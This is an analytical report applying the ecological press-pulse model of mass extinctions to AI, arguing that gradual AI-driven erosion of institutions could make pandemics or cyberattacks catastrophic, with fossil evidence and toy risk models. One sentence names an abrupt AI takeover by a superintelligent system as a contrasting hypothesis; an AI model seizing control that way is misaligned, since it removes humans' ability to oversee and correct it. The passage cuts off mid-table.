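# Slow AI-driven erosion followed by a sudden shock: the press-pulse model applied to catastrophic risk

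## Slow damage, then a sudden shock: the idea and its terms

According to the press-pulse model, the worst mass extinctions happened when a long stress on ecosystems, the press, coincided with a sudden blow, the pulse. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) might harm human societies in a similar way, by slowly weakening them over years until they can't withstand a shock they would once have survived.

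The same new respiratory virus reaches two hypothetical countries, each with ten million people, in the same week. One country is in good order, but the other's institutions have weakened over the past ten years. Its regional newspapers have closed, and most people now get their news from sources they only half believe. Its health agency stopped replacing epidemiologists when they retired, and the laboratory that used to examine unusual samples now sends them abroad. None of these changes killed many people, and in an ordinary winter the two countries have similar death rates.

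The intact country's laboratory notices a strange cluster of pneumonia in the second week, while the weakened country's laboratory doesn't notice it until the fifth. If infections double every five days, the three-week delay multiplies them by 2^(21/5), or about eighteen, before anyone decides how to respond. When the weakened country's health minister goes on television to ask people to stay at home, much of the audience assumes that she is lying.

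The ten years of losses are a press: a stress that lasts long enough to change a system's condition. The virus is a pulse, a sudden, short and severe disturbance. It is also a hazard, which means an event or process that could cause harm, considered apart from what it strikes. The hazard is identical in the two countries. What differs is vulnerability, the property of a system that determines how much harm a given hazard does to it. (Engineers often keep "hazard" for accidents and natural events and use "threat" for deliberate attacks, as Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, note. Here "hazard" covers both, since a cyberattack can be a pulse as easily as a virus can.)

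Nearly all of the extra vulnerability in this example comes from a loss of response capacity, which is a society's ability to notice a threat, decide what to do, coordinate and act. Vulnerability can also have other sources. For example, a country with an older population would suffer more from the same virus however good its laboratories were.

The epidemic in the weakened country is a compound shock, a pulse that does more harm because it strikes a system already weakened by a press. The two stresses may also interact. Suppose the decade of decline would kill 1,000 people without any virus, and the virus would kill 10,000 in a country that had not declined. If 11,000 people die in the weakened country, the harms have merely added up. If 40,000 die, the interaction is synergistic, meaning the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. The interaction can also be antagonistic,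 meaning the joint effect is smaller than that sum. For example, a decline that has emptied the trains and offices gives a virus fewer chances to spread.

### Resilience and tipping points

Resilience has many definitions, and Mentges and colleagues mention one review that compared 251 of them. Here it means the size of the largest shock a system can take and still return to its former working state. Many ecologists use it to mean how fast the system returns. *Fundamentals of Microbial Community Resistance and Resilience* (Shade, Peter and colleagues, 2012) separates how little a system changes under a disturbance (resistance) from how fast it recovers (resilience), and gives an index for each.

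Their indices work for hospitals as well as microbes. Suppose each country's hospitals normally treat 100 patients a day, and the number falls by D at the worst point. Resistance is then 1 − 2D/(100 + D), where 1 means no change. A fall to 80 in the intact country scores 0.67, and a fall to 40 in the weakened one scores 0.25. The index for speed of return is [2D/(D + G) − 1]/t, where G is the gap that remains t weeks after the low point. If after ten weeks the intact country's hospitals are back at 100 and the weakened country's have risen to 70, they score 0.1 and 0.033 per week.

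These are sensible numbers, but nobody can calculate them until a shock has happened. That makes them little use for judging beforehand whether ten years of decline have left a country fragile, unless smaller shocks have occurred in the meantime. This is the main reason to define resilience as a capacity that exists before the shock, as most of the engineering literature does.

Shade and colleagues take a picture from ecology that shows how a press and a pulse could work together. A ball rests in a basin on a hilly landscape. The ball is the system's present state, and the basin is everything that pulls the system back to that state after a disturbance. A pulse pushes the ball, while a press can change the shape of the landscape. If years of stress have made the basin shallow, a push that used to rock the ball now sends it over the rim into another basin, and getting it back may be hard.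 The rim is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks move it to another state.

Compound shocks can happen without tipping points, though. The weakened country could lose four times as many people as the intact one and still return to its earlier state after some hard years.

### Where the words come from

Bender, Case and Gilpin introduced the terms "press" and "pulse" in a 1984 paper on perturbation experiments in ecology. An experimenter who removes half the snails from a pond once has applied a pulse, and one who keeps removing them has applied a press. *Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness*, a paper on population ecology, notes that a system recovering from a pulse heads back to its old stable state, whereas a press alters the stable state. Stream ecologists later used the terms for floods and landslides. In *Press-pulse*, Arens and West (2008) cited the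 1984 paper and applied its terms to the fossil record. They count asteroid impacts as pulses, and long volcanic episodes and changes in climate and sea level as presses. After statistically comparing extinction across geological intervals, they proposed that the greatest extinctions require a press and a pulse together. This is an empirical claim, whereas the 1984 terms only sorted disturbances by how long they last, so one can use the terms without accepting the claim.

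### A press or a ramp?

A third term, the ramp, may suit AI better. *The evolving legacy of disturbance in stream ecology* (2010), a review of the field, credits the ecologist Lake with adding it in 2000. A press rises, often sharply, and then holds at a roughly constant level, as when a landslide keeps feeding sediment into a river, whereas a ramp keeps growing, like a prolonged drought. *Potential sources of time lags in calibrating species distribution models* nearly reverses these meanings, using "press" for a gradual change and "ramp" for an abrupt one.

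The date of the shock matters more under a ramp than under a press. Suppose a country has a response capacity of 100, and a certain pandemic overwhelms any country below 50. A press that removes 30 leaves the country at 70, and it will get through the pandemic whether the virus arrives next year or in thirty years. It may even adapt and recover some of the lost capacity. A ramp that removes 3 a year also leaves the country at 70 after ten years, so an observer at that point could not tell the two apart. But during the seventeenth year the country drops below 50, and from then on the same pandemic overwhelms it. A ramp that never stops will eventually cause a catastrophe without a shock, and the press-pulse model then no longer describes what is happening.

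AI currently looks like a ramp, because systems grow more capable and people hand them more work every year. The closest published argument to the press-pulse claim also describes a ramp. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which small AI harms wear down resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a jagged line of disruption that climbs toward a critical threshold, with local recoveries on the way, and compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, which is also a ramp.

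But that settles only the shape of the cause. The abstract of Lake's *Disturbance, patchiness, and diversity in streams* warns against confusing a disturbance with the response to it, because either can be a pulse, a press or a ramp, and the two need not match. Steady growth in the use of AI could close a newspaper for good (a press), thin out a profession over decades (a ramp), or cause a brief panic about fake videos that passes as people learn to check (a pulse). AI as a cause therefore seems to be a ramp for now, perhaps flattening into a press once most of the people and firms that can use it do, while its effects on particular institutions could take any of the three forms. From here on, this report uses "press" for lasting stress of either kind, and "ramp" only where continued growth changes the argument.

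Whether a disturbance is a press or a pulse also depends on the timescale of what it affects. Shade and colleagues point out that a falling tree can be a press for the microbes in the soil beneath it and a pulse for the plants nearby, because the microbes live through many generations while the trunk lies there. Arens and West describe their presses as placing "multi-generational stress on ecosystems". AI does not meet that standard, since the systems now in wide use have not been around for even one human generation. The analogy works only if the relevant timescale is that of institutions, such as how long a newsroom takes to lose its experienced reporters or a hospital takes to train a new team. Ten years is long enough by that measure. But this departs from the original model, which is a reason to rely on the fossil record only for the general pattern.

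### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The standard definition of existential risk, given in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), is a little wider because it covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. A global catastrophe is less severe, and scholars set the threshold at very different levels. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, whereas the Global Challenges Foundation, which studies such risks, uses 10 percent of the world's population. In this report, a global catastrophe is an event that kills about a tenth of humanity (some 800 million people) or more, or does comparable harm.

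Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step from one of these levels to the next needs its own evidence. People arguing about AI easily move between levels without it. Global economic disruption does not imply the collapse of civilization. A collapse does not imply extinction either, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Even a collapse that lasts for centuries is not existential if the survivors can eventually rebuild.

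They also give a formula that shows where a press could affect the risk. Let p be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and Q the probability that humanity, given such a catastrophe, still avoids every permanent bad outcome. The probability of an existential catastrophe arising this way is p × (1 − Q). With made-up values of 10 percent for p and 95 percent for Q, that is 0.5 percent. A long erosion of institutions could plausibly raise p and lower Q, since the people who would stop a disaster are often the same ones who would rebuild after it. Fairly modest changes in both, to 15 percent for p and 90 percent for Q, would triple the result to 1.5 percent.

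Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for existential outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence over civilization. These outcomes may deserve as much worry, but the press-pulse model doesn't apply to them because they involve no pulse.

### The claim about AI

In the AI version of the claim, AI weakens, over years, the information that people rely on, the institutions that make and carry out decisions, and the skills that both need. In quiet times most of this damage has little effect, and no single part of it is a catastrophe. A pandemic, war, cyberattack or financial crash then does far more harm than it would have if society had not been weakened, possibly enough to become a global catastrophe.

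On this view, AI is a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of catastrophe from other causes without being a catastrophe itself. Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, by contrast, holds that AI destroys humanity's prospects through one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The claim is also weaker than Kasirzadeh's own accumulative hypothesis, because it does not require an unrecoverable collapse, or any collapse at all. It depends on AI's net effect. AI may well help a laboratory notice a strange pneumonia sooner, and if such gains outweigh the losses, there is no press.

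No author seems to have applied the press-pulse model to AI by name. The claim combines the pattern of slow stress followed by a sudden blow from extinction studies, the account of why a weakened system fails from resilience theory, and the list of slow harms from research on AI risk. The combination could be wrong even if each part is right. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) attempts a similar transfer, applying ideas from ecology and metal fatigue to science as a social institution. Sobkowicz argues that damage may be building up in science even as its output keeps growing. The transfer requires adding a strategic adversary who chooses where to apply the load, which neither metals nor ecosystems have.

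The same addition is necessary here because a hostile state or a criminal group can wait until a country has lost the ability to respond, or can help to bring that about. For wars and cyberattacks, the press may therefore raise the probability of the pulse as well as the harm it does. The fossil record is no guide to this effect, because volcanic eruptions don't affect when an asteroid hits.

If the claim holds up, it affects two practical decisions. The first is how much of the effort that now goes into particular hazards, or into preventing an AI takeover, should go instead into improving the condition of the societies that any hazard would strike. The second is what governments and researchers would have to track to detect the erosion, and its interaction with shocks, while there is still time to repair the damage.

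## The evidence from mass extinctions

Palaeontologists used to explain each mass extinction mostly by circumstances specific to it. Arens and West looked for a mechanism that could explain many of them. They began with an existing suggestion that the worst extinctions happened when heavy volcanism coincided with an asteroid or comet impact. They used impacts to represent the pulse and flood basalts to represent the press. A flood basalt is a series of eruptions that pours out lava for hundreds of thousands of years and buries a whole region.

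Arens and West's 2008 paper covers 73 geological intervals (stages and substages) of the Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, roughly the past 252 million years. They compared the percentage of genera that died out in intervals with a flood basalt eruption, an impact, both or neither. Elevated extinction was most frequent in the intervals with both. Neither eruptions alone nor impacts alone raised its frequency by a statistically significant amount. At a conference two years earlier, Arens and West had reported a similar pattern for marine animals over the whole Phanerozoic, the roughly 540 million years with abundant fossils. Average extinction rates were about as high with one of the two causes as with neither, and higher with both.

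They also found that larger craters and larger lava fields were not associated with greater extinction overall, but that larger craters were when an impact and an eruption coincided. This is what one would expect if the harm from an impact depends on the condition of whatever it strikes. Impact specialists had been moving toward a similar idea. According to *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time*, they first looked for a single "kill curve" that would convert the size of a crater into a share of species lost, and later recognised that there may be a family of such curves, which differ with the conditions at the time.

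However, the 73 intervals span 252 million years and average about 3.5 million years each, so an eruption and an impact in the same interval could be a million years apart. The impact could also have come first, before anything had weakened the ecosystems it struck.

The overlaps are also too few for a robust statistical evaluation, according to Algeo and Shen (2023) in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, though they call the hypothesis "inherently plausible". In a made-up example, four intervals had both causes and three of those had elevated extinction. If a laboratory then redated one crater and moved it out of an interval with elevated extinction, the score would drop to two out of three, and the group with eruptions alone would gain an interval with elevated extinction. Only one full mass extinction, the one that ended the Cretaceous period 66 million years ago,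 coincides with both an impact and giant eruptions, according to Science News' *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs' death*.

### A later test with better dates

Later evidence weighs against the finding that eruptions do little by themselves. Green, Renne and Keller (2022), in *Continental flood basalts drive Phanerozoic extinctions*, measured how closely eruptions line up with the boundaries between geological stages, which geologists define by changes in fossils. The dates of both are uncertain, so they treated each date as a probability curve, p(t) for a boundary and q(t) for an eruption. The integral ∫p(t)q(t)dt is large when the two curves overlap and near zero when they don't. They summed this integral over every pair of boundary and eruption, then repeated the calculation for about 100 million sets of randomly placed boundaries.

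Only about one random list in 16,400 lined up with the eruptions as well as the real boundaries do. For the five largest mass extinctions alone, the figure was about one in two million. Without the five volcanic provinces that coincide with mass extinctions, it was still one in 9,840. Impacts had a much weaker link with extinctions, which was statistically significant only when the list included Chicxulub, the Mexican crater from the end of the Cretaceous. Better dating had already ruled out other candidates. The Manicouagan crater, about 100 kilometres across, looked like a possible cause of the end-Triassic extinction until geologists found that it was some 14 million years too old.

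Green and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim that the greatest extinctions require both an eruption and an impact. An impact might still make the effects of an eruption worse, because they did not compare eruptions that coincided with an impact against eruptions that didn't.

The rate of eruption may explain why the size of a lava field seemed not to matter. Extinction correlates better with this rate (volume divided by duration) than with volume. When the same amount of lava erupts slowly, rock weathering has time to remove the carbon dioxide from the air. Arens and West concluded in 2006 that the combination of press and pulse, rather than the magnitude of either, accounts for the worst extinctions, but they may have measured the magnitude of the press in the wrong way.

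### Widening the two categories

Arens and West could not explain every interval of high extinction in their own data by volcanism and impacts, so they widened the theory to allow any kind of press and any kind of pulse. They added incursions of oxygen-starved (anoxic) water into shallow seas to impacts as pulses, because these incursions are also sudden and kill on a large scale. They added changes in climate and sea level to volcanism as presses.

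In the 2006 version they stated the general hypothesis first and then chose eruptions and impacts as measurable stand-ins, so this was not just an attempt to save the theory after the fact. But their statistics cover only the stand-ins, and the wider theory is much harder to refute. Climate and sea level have changed almost continuously throughout Earth's history, so nearly every interval contains a press. Most kinds of disturbance at sea also reduce the oxygen in the water, as Algeo and Shen point out, so nearly every large marine extinction will come with a pulse. The volcanism may also cause the loss of oxygen, in which case a single cause is counted as both press and pulse.

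To be refutable, the press-pulse model would need rules fixed in advance for how fast sea level must change to count as a press and how much of the seafloor must lose its oxygen to count as a pulse. Researchers would then have to date both without looking at the extinction record. Without such rules, anyone who searches the rocks around a large extinction will find a press and a pulse. The claim about AI runs the same risk, because every decade contains some institutional decline and every disaster has a trigger.

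### Short-term change on top of a long-term trend

There are few double catastrophes to study, so another line of work uses ordinary climate change, which is much more common. In *Extinction risk controlled by interaction of long-term and short-term climate change*, Mathes, van Dijk and colleagues (2021) examined fossil genera from eight groups, including bivalves, reptiles and mammals, to test whether a short-term change in temperature did more harm when it continued a long-term trend than when it reversed one. Short-term warming on top of long-term warming, or cooling on top of cooling, raised extinction risk by up to 40 percent. If 10 genera in 100 would otherwise have died out, at most 14 would do so with this increase. The effect was about as large as that of a genus's geographic range or abundance.

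Mathes and colleagues call temperature changes in the same direction "synergistic" and those in opposite directions "antagonistic". The labels do not describe how the harms combine.

The most likely mechanism is that many lineages keep the same climatic preferences for a very long time. For example, a genus of clams might tolerate water between 18 and 28°C and be comfortable at 23. If a long warming takes its home waters to 27, a further rise of two degrees kills it, whereas a fall of two degrees brings the water closer to the temperature it prefers and can leave it safer than it was before the short-term change. So a press makes a pulse worse only if both push in the same direction. A country that has lost its epidemiologists is less able to respond to a virus, but that loss does not obviously make it more vulnerable to a stock market crash.

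*The effect of climate legacies on extinction dynamics*, a 2025 systematic review by Mathes, Pimiento and colleagues, covered 207 studies of climate and extinction. Only 20 of them considered the influence of earlier climates, and only seven quantified it. In six of those seven, including the earlier climate explained extinction better. The 40 percent figure in the review comes from the 2021 paper, so the review doesn't replicate it. Some of the other studies cover much shorter timescales, such as last year's weather and the breeding of whooping cranes, or day-to-day temperatures and bush crickets. One analysis of the whole Phanerozoic found that past temperature explained less of the extinction record than the temperature at the time.

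The review also notes that when a changing climate removes some species, the loss can make the remaining ones more vulnerable to the next change, but it can also protect them from it. This protective effect works against the model.

In simulations, starting conditions can change extinction by far more than 40 percent. In *Why the Early Paleozoic was intrinsically prone to marine extinction*, global warming drove about 6 percent of model species extinct in Cambrian and Ordovician oceans, but less than 1 percent in later oceans. The model varied the arrangement of the continents and the background climate. The early oceans were vulnerable even though no recent press had weakened them, so this is evidence that vulnerability matters in general.

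### The end of the Cretaceous

An asteroid hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago, and about three quarters of all species disappeared. Flood basalts were erupting at the time in the Deccan Traps of western India, and the eruptions lasted some 750,000 years in all. Algeo and Shen think that if the eruptions contributed to the extinction, they probably did so by creating widespread stress that made the impact more severe. For this to be right, much of the volcanism must have come before the impact, and its effects must have lasted until then and made the impact deadlier, all of which geologists dispute.

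Studies of the Deccan eruptions disagree about whether most of the lava came before or after the extinction. *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Sprain, Renne and colleagues, 2019) uses argon isotope dating to place about 75 percent of the volume after it. According to *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026), a geologist's essay, a November 2025 study by Kale and colleagues recalculated volumes from more than 80 sections of lava and placed around 70 percent in the 300,000 years before the extinction. Kale and colleagues think ecosystems were already failing when the asteroid hit. Renne, Sprain and colleagues (2015) found that the eruptions became larger and more episodic at about the time of the impact, and suggested that the two may be causally related. If the impact did intensify the eruptions, the pulse strengthened the press,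 and most of the press came too late to weaken ecosystems before the impact.

Even a large early eruption matters only if its damage lasted until the impact. Climate scientists from Utrecht and Manchester studied molecules that bacteria had left in fossil peat in the United States, whose structure depends on the temperature at which the bacteria lived. They found that temperatures fell by at least 5°C about 30,000 years before the impact, which they attribute to volcanic sulphur. Temperatures had returned to their earlier level by about 20,000 years before the impact, according to Utrecht University's *Massive volcanic eruptions did not cause the extinction of dinosaurs*. The researchers concluded that volcanism probably played only a small part in the extinction. By contrast, Sharma, Adatte and colleagues (2025), in *Paleoenvironmental implications of Deccan volcanism relative to the Cretaceous-Paleogene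 (K-Pg) mass extinction*, studied 26 layers of weathered soil between the lava flows and inferred acid rain and a water cycle that became more unstable as the extinction approached. But those soils formed on the lava itself, where conditions were probably the worst on the planet.

The fossils don't suggest a world close to collapse before the asteroid hit. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* reports that some plankton shrank during the volcanic warming, some shells were fragmentary, and the mammals of one American region changed twice in the last 650,000 years of the Cretaceous. But plankton, ammonites, clams and snails show no rise in extinction in the last few hundred thousand years, when the volcanism was at its height by Kale's dating. The essay concludes that the eruptions could have had a causal role only if significant extinctions came before the asteroid. That condition is too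 strict, because a press may do little visible harm until the shock arrives. The weakened country in the opening example also had a normal death rate in ordinary winters.

Signs of whether the system was still working are better evidence, and most support the essay's view. Living plankton take light carbon out of the surface water, and some of it sinks when they die, so the shells of surface creatures contain less light carbon than those of deep-sea creatures. That difference persisted until the impact and vanished immediately afterwards. The ocean's chemistry had also recovered from an earlier spell of acidity some 200,000 years before the impact.

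Any remaining stress may have made no difference. The palaeontologists David Fastovsky and Antoine Bercovici, whom the essay quotes, argue that the impact obliterated large areas and shocked the rest so badly that the ecosystems' prior health was irrelevant. Climate simulations by Chiarenza, Farnsworth and colleagues, which Sever reported on for Science News in 2020, support this. When impact dust dimmed the sun by 10 percent, almost all suitable habitat for dinosaurs disappeared, and at 15 percent none remained. No volcanic scenario removed nearly as much. In the same simulations, carbon dioxide from the Deccan eruptions warmed the planet and shortened the recovery of temperatures by about ten years, from at least 30 years to at least 20. If that is correct, the volcanism reduced the harm from the impact, and the interaction was antagonistic.

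Some geologists still argue for a joint cause. According to Dartmouth's *What Killed Dinosaurs and Other Life on Earth?*, Green thinks the Deccan eruptions were on course to cause a widespread extinction even without the asteroid. On balance, the evidence suggests that the impact caused the extinction and that the effect of the eruptions was somewhere between slightly harmful and slightly helpful. The one mass extinction with both of the model's original elements, massive eruptions and an impact, therefore gives the press-pulse model only weak support.

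### The end of the Permian

The largest extinction, 252 million years ago, happened just before the period covered by the 2008 sample. It is a serious problem for the narrow version of the theory because it coincided with an enormous flood basalt eruption, the Siberian Traps, but with no accepted impact. Algeo and Shen recount that a report of extraterrestrial helium in rocks of the right age, a possible sign of an impact, could not be reproduced. They attribute this extinction to the eruptions, which warmed the planet by more than 10°C, and the end-Triassic extinction to another flood basalt.

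A defender of the model can reply that the Siberian volcanism supplied its own pulse. According to *Initial pulse of Siberian Traps sills as the trigger of the end-Permian mass extinction*, the trigger was a burst of magma that spread sideways underground in sheets, or sills, baking sediments rich in volatile material and releasing huge quantities of gas. That would make the killing phase sudden, though palaeontologists disagree about how sudden. *Thermal and nutrient stress drove Permian–Triassic shallow marine extinctions* describes a long dispute over whether the extinction came in one burst, in two, or over a longer interval.

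This reply keeps the terms "press" and "pulse" but drops the idea that two independent events coincided. The eruptions and the burst of gas had the same source. They were one process, which sped up until it exceeded what the oceans and atmosphere could absorb. This resembles the AI scenario in which the ramp never stops.

The Siberian eruptions did much more damage than the Deccan ones partly because of the underlying rock. The thickest Deccan lavas lay mostly over granite, which gives off little gas when magma heats it. The oceans had also changed. Henehan and Witts (2023), in *Continental flood basalts do not drive later Phanerozoic extinctions*, point out that by the time of the Deccan eruptions, plankton with chalky shells had spread through the open sea and covered the deep seafloor with carbonate that could neutralise added carbon dioxide. They object to treating all flood basalts as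 equivalent. Green, Renne and Keller (2023), in *Reply to Henehan and Witts*, repeated their test on the past 190 million years alone and maintained that eruptions still drove extinctions in that period. Whoever is right about the statistics, the harm done by a press of a given size can vary greatly with what the system has available to absorb it.

### Experiments on digital organisms

Biologists can't rerun a real mass extinction such as the Permian, but they can simulate one on a computer. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions*, Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues (2012) did this with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. Some resources exist only as by-products of what other programs do, so the programs come to depend on one another.

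Yedid and colleagues let each community evolve for 100,000 time steps. For the strong press, they cut the inflow of resources by 99 percent for 5,000 steps. For the strong pulse, they killed all but 4 of 3,600 organisms at once, at random. The communities then had 100,000 steps to recover. As one measure of lost evolutionary history, the researchers checked whether the latest common ancestor of the whole community was still the same at the end. If it had changed, at least one of the oldest branches of the family tree had died out. The ancestor was unchanged in 89 percent of undisturbed runs, 48 percent of runs with the strong pulse, and 20 percent of runs with the strong press. By a second measure, the share of old branching points that survived, the two strong treatments did not differ significantly. Milder versions of both treatments had small effects.

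The press seems to have done lasting damage because of the survivors it selected. Scarcity favoured programs that copied themselves quickly and did little else, so the community had to evolve its lost functions again when resources returned. In an earlier experiment by the same group, communities took longer to recover from a press than from a pulse. The random survivors of a pulse had kept their abilities and could expand into an almost empty world. A newspaper that gets through ten lean years by closing its investigative desk may be like the programs that survived the scarcity. It still publishes every day, but it can't do investigative work when the money returns.

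Yedid and colleagues never applied a pulse to a community that was already under a press, so these experiments do not test the press-pulse model itself. A simple experiment could test it by comparing the press alone, the pulse alone, the pulse at the end of the press, and an undisturbed control. The outcome isn't obvious. Programs that copy themselves quickly might refill the space after a cull sooner than their more capable ancestors, while the community permanently lost more of its functions.

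### What carries over to societies

The fossil record provides no number that applies to a country. Algeo and Shen attribute its five largest extinctions to at least three kinds of cause, and only one of the five combined an impact with a flood basalt. Any estimate of how much worse a shock becomes in a weakened society has to come from human history, which has more cases and better dates.

The timescales differ so much that durations don't transfer either, but the comparison between how long damage lasts and how soon the next shock comes may. The volcanic cooling before the Cretaceous impact at Chicxulub lasted perhaps 10,000 years, and impacts that large are so rare that the two were unlikely to overlap. Societies face smaller shocks much more often. A country whose institutions take twenty years to rebuild will probably face a financial crisis or an epidemic before it has finished. For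 this reason, the press-pulse pattern should be more common among societies than among ecosystems.

Fastovsky and Bercovici's objection also applies to societies. If a shock would destroy even a healthy country, prior weakness adds little to the harm. If AI erodes institutions, the erosion should add the most harm in shocks that an intact society would get through with difficulty, such as a bad pandemic.

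The biggest difference is that societies can foresee shocks and repair damage. Ammonites could not prepare for an asteroid, whereas a government can stockpile vaccines, train replacements for retiring staff, and notice that a laboratory has become slow. The analogy is therefore too pessimistic in general. This difference may not be reassuring in the case of AI, because noticing problems and organising repairs are among the abilities that AI would erode in this scenario. A government also has to recognise the weakness in time. Geologists with decades of measurements still disagree about whether ecosystems were already weak when the asteroid hit 66 million years ago. A health ministry has to make a similar judgement before the shock, but it can run drills and learn from small outbreaks.

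## What it means for two stresses to compound

Suppose countries with weak institutions lose more lives to disasters than countries with strong ones. Weak institutions may make each disaster deadlier. They may also make disasters more frequent, for instance because a neighbour is more willing to attack a country that can't respond. Or another cause, such as poverty, may produce both the weak institutions and the disasters. In that case, repairing the institutions would save fewer lives than the comparison suggests, and perhaps none. People use "compound" for all three situations, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

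Ecologists distinguish two ways in which stressors, meaning anything that harms an ecosystem, can interact. Orr, Macaulay and colleagues (2024), in *Studying interactions among anthropogenic stressors in freshwater ecosystems*, call it an intensity interaction when one stressor changes the amount of another, as a drought can change the concentration of pollutants in a river. In an effect interaction, one stressor changes how much harm a given amount of another does. Road salt can change the harm done by pyrethroid insecticides, which act on the sodium channels of nerve cells, but not the harm done by organophosphates, which work differently.

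AI could compound with shocks in all three ways. The distrusted health minister is an example of the first, and the hostile state that waits for weakness is an example of the second. AI could also be a common cause, if criminals use it to write malware while firms use it to replace the security staff who would have caught the malware. Attacks would then increase as defences weakened, although neither change caused the other.

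### Risk as a product

A simple model separates how often shocks occur from how much harm they do. Let h be the chance that a particular shock, such as a severe pandemic, occurs in a given year, and let v be the chance that it becomes a catastrophe if it occurs. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then h × v. Any values given here for h and v are invented.

| | h | v | Yearly risk | Risk over 20 years |
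|---|---|---|---|---|
| No press | 2% | 5% | 0.10% | 2.0% |
| Press raises v only | 2% | 15% | 0.30% | 5.8% |
| Press raises h only | 3% | 5% | 0.15% | 3.0% |
| Press raises both | 3% | 15% | 0.45% | 8.6% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − hv)^20, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty years.

Raising v alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and raising h alone adds 0.05. Adding both to the original 0.1 percent gives 0.35 percent, but multiplying the new h by the new v gives 0.45 percent. The extra 0.1 points are the increase in h times the increase in v (1 percent × 10 percent). They come from shocks that the press both caused and made catastrophic.

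A ramp that reaches the same values creates less risk over the twenty years, because the early years are still fairly safe. If h and v climb evenly from the top row to the bottom row in that time, the total risk is about 5 percent instead of 8.6, though both may keep climbing afterward.

When a common cause raises both h and v, multiplying their averages underestimates the risk. Suppose a country spends half its years in good condition, with h at 1 percent and v at 2.5 percent, and the other half in bad condition, with h at 3 percent and v at 7.5 percent. The averages are still 2 and 5 percent, and multiplying them gives a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. The true average risk is 0.125 percent, a quarter higher, because most of the shocks arrive in the bad years, when v is also higher. The difference is the covariance of h and v. An analyst who estimated the frequency of cyberattacks and the state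 of a country's defences separately, and then multiplied them, would make this mistake.

The model also needs a separate h and v for each kind of shock. Suppose there are five kinds, each with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and a press triples v for only one of them. The total risk rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7 percent, a 40 percent increase. To triple the total, the press would have to damage something a society needs in every kind of emergency. The claim about AI therefore depends more on general response capacity than on any particular skill.

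The model treats every year as a fresh start, which is its least realistic feature. A pandemic that stops short of catastrophe can leave hospitals either exhausted or better prepared when the next one arrives.

### Synergy depends on the baseline

By the definition used so far, the 0.45 percent in the table counts as synergy, but it doesn't if the effects are expected to multiply. The press tripled v and raised h by half, so the yearly risk should grow by a factor of 3 × 1.5, or 4.5, which is exactly how much it grew. A joint risk of 0.40 percent could correctly be reported as synergy against the additive expectation of 0.35 percent, or as antagonism against the multiplicative expectation of 0.45 percent.

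With death rates, switching to a multiplicative baseline has the opposite result. Suppose a pesticide kills 40 percent of the insects in a tank and a parasite kills 30 percent. The additive baseline is the sum, 70 percent. The multiplicative baseline is lower because the parasite can't kill an insect that is already dead. If the two act independently, 60 percent survive the pesticide and 70 percent of those survive the parasite, so 42 percent live and 58 percent die. A joint death rate of 65 percent is antagonistic against the additive baseline but synergistic against the multiplicative one.

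Another baseline, dominance, assumes that the joint effect equals the effect of the stronger stressor. For the insects that would be 40 percent, the same as without the parasite. In *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems*, Morris, Loewen and colleagues tested three baselines, including dominance, on 296 experimental combinations of warming with another stressor. Dominance usually predicted best.

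An experiment with lake water shows how much the choice can matter. Stelzer, Mesman and colleagues (2022), in *Phytoplankton responses to repeated pulse perturbations*, filled eighteen ten-litre containers with water from a Dutch lake. As the press, they enriched twelve containers with phosphate in three steps, leaving six as controls. As the pulse, they treated part of the water in every container with hydrogen peroxide, which kills algae and releases the nutrients in their cells. They did this three times in 105 days. The resulting swings in chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae, were larger in the enriched water than in the controls, but no larger as a proportion of the level before each pulse.

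So the press made the pulse worse in absolute terms but not in relative terms. A biologist asking whether enrichment has weakened the algal community's resistance will look at the proportion and conclude that it hasn't. The managers of a waterworks downstream have to deal with the actual amount of algae, so for them enrichment has made every disturbance worse.

For judging catastrophic risk, the waterworks' view seems right, because an extra 0.1 points of yearly risk is just as deadly whether or not a multiplicative model predicted it. The multiplicative baseline is still useful for working out mechanisms, since a joint effect above it suggests that the press does something beyond raising h and v separately. But the claim about AI doesn't require a joint effect that large. In the product model, a press without a shock causes no catastrophe, so any rise in v is already a synergy between press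 and pulse in the additive sense.

### A system with a threshold

The product model takes v as given and doesn't explain why a press would raise it. One possible explanation uses a standard equation for a system with two stable states, which puts the ball and the basin into mathematics:

dx/dt = x − x³ + a

Here x is the condition of a society, on a scale where −1 is normal working order and +1 is collapse. The left side, dx/dt, is how fast that condition changes when nothing disturbs it. The parameter a is the press, and a shock suddenly increases x.

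With no press (a = 0), the society can rest at −1 (its normal state), 0, or +1 (collapse). It drifts to −1 from any point below 0 and to +1 from any point above, so 0 is the threshold, and only a push of more than 1.0 can move the society past it from the normal state. As a rises, the normal state moves right and the threshold moves left, until they meet when a is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value, the society collapses without any push.

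| Press (a) | Normal resting state | Push needed to tip it | Share of shocks big enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.15 | −0.91 | 0.76 | 10% |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 26% |
| just over 0.385 | none | 0 | all |

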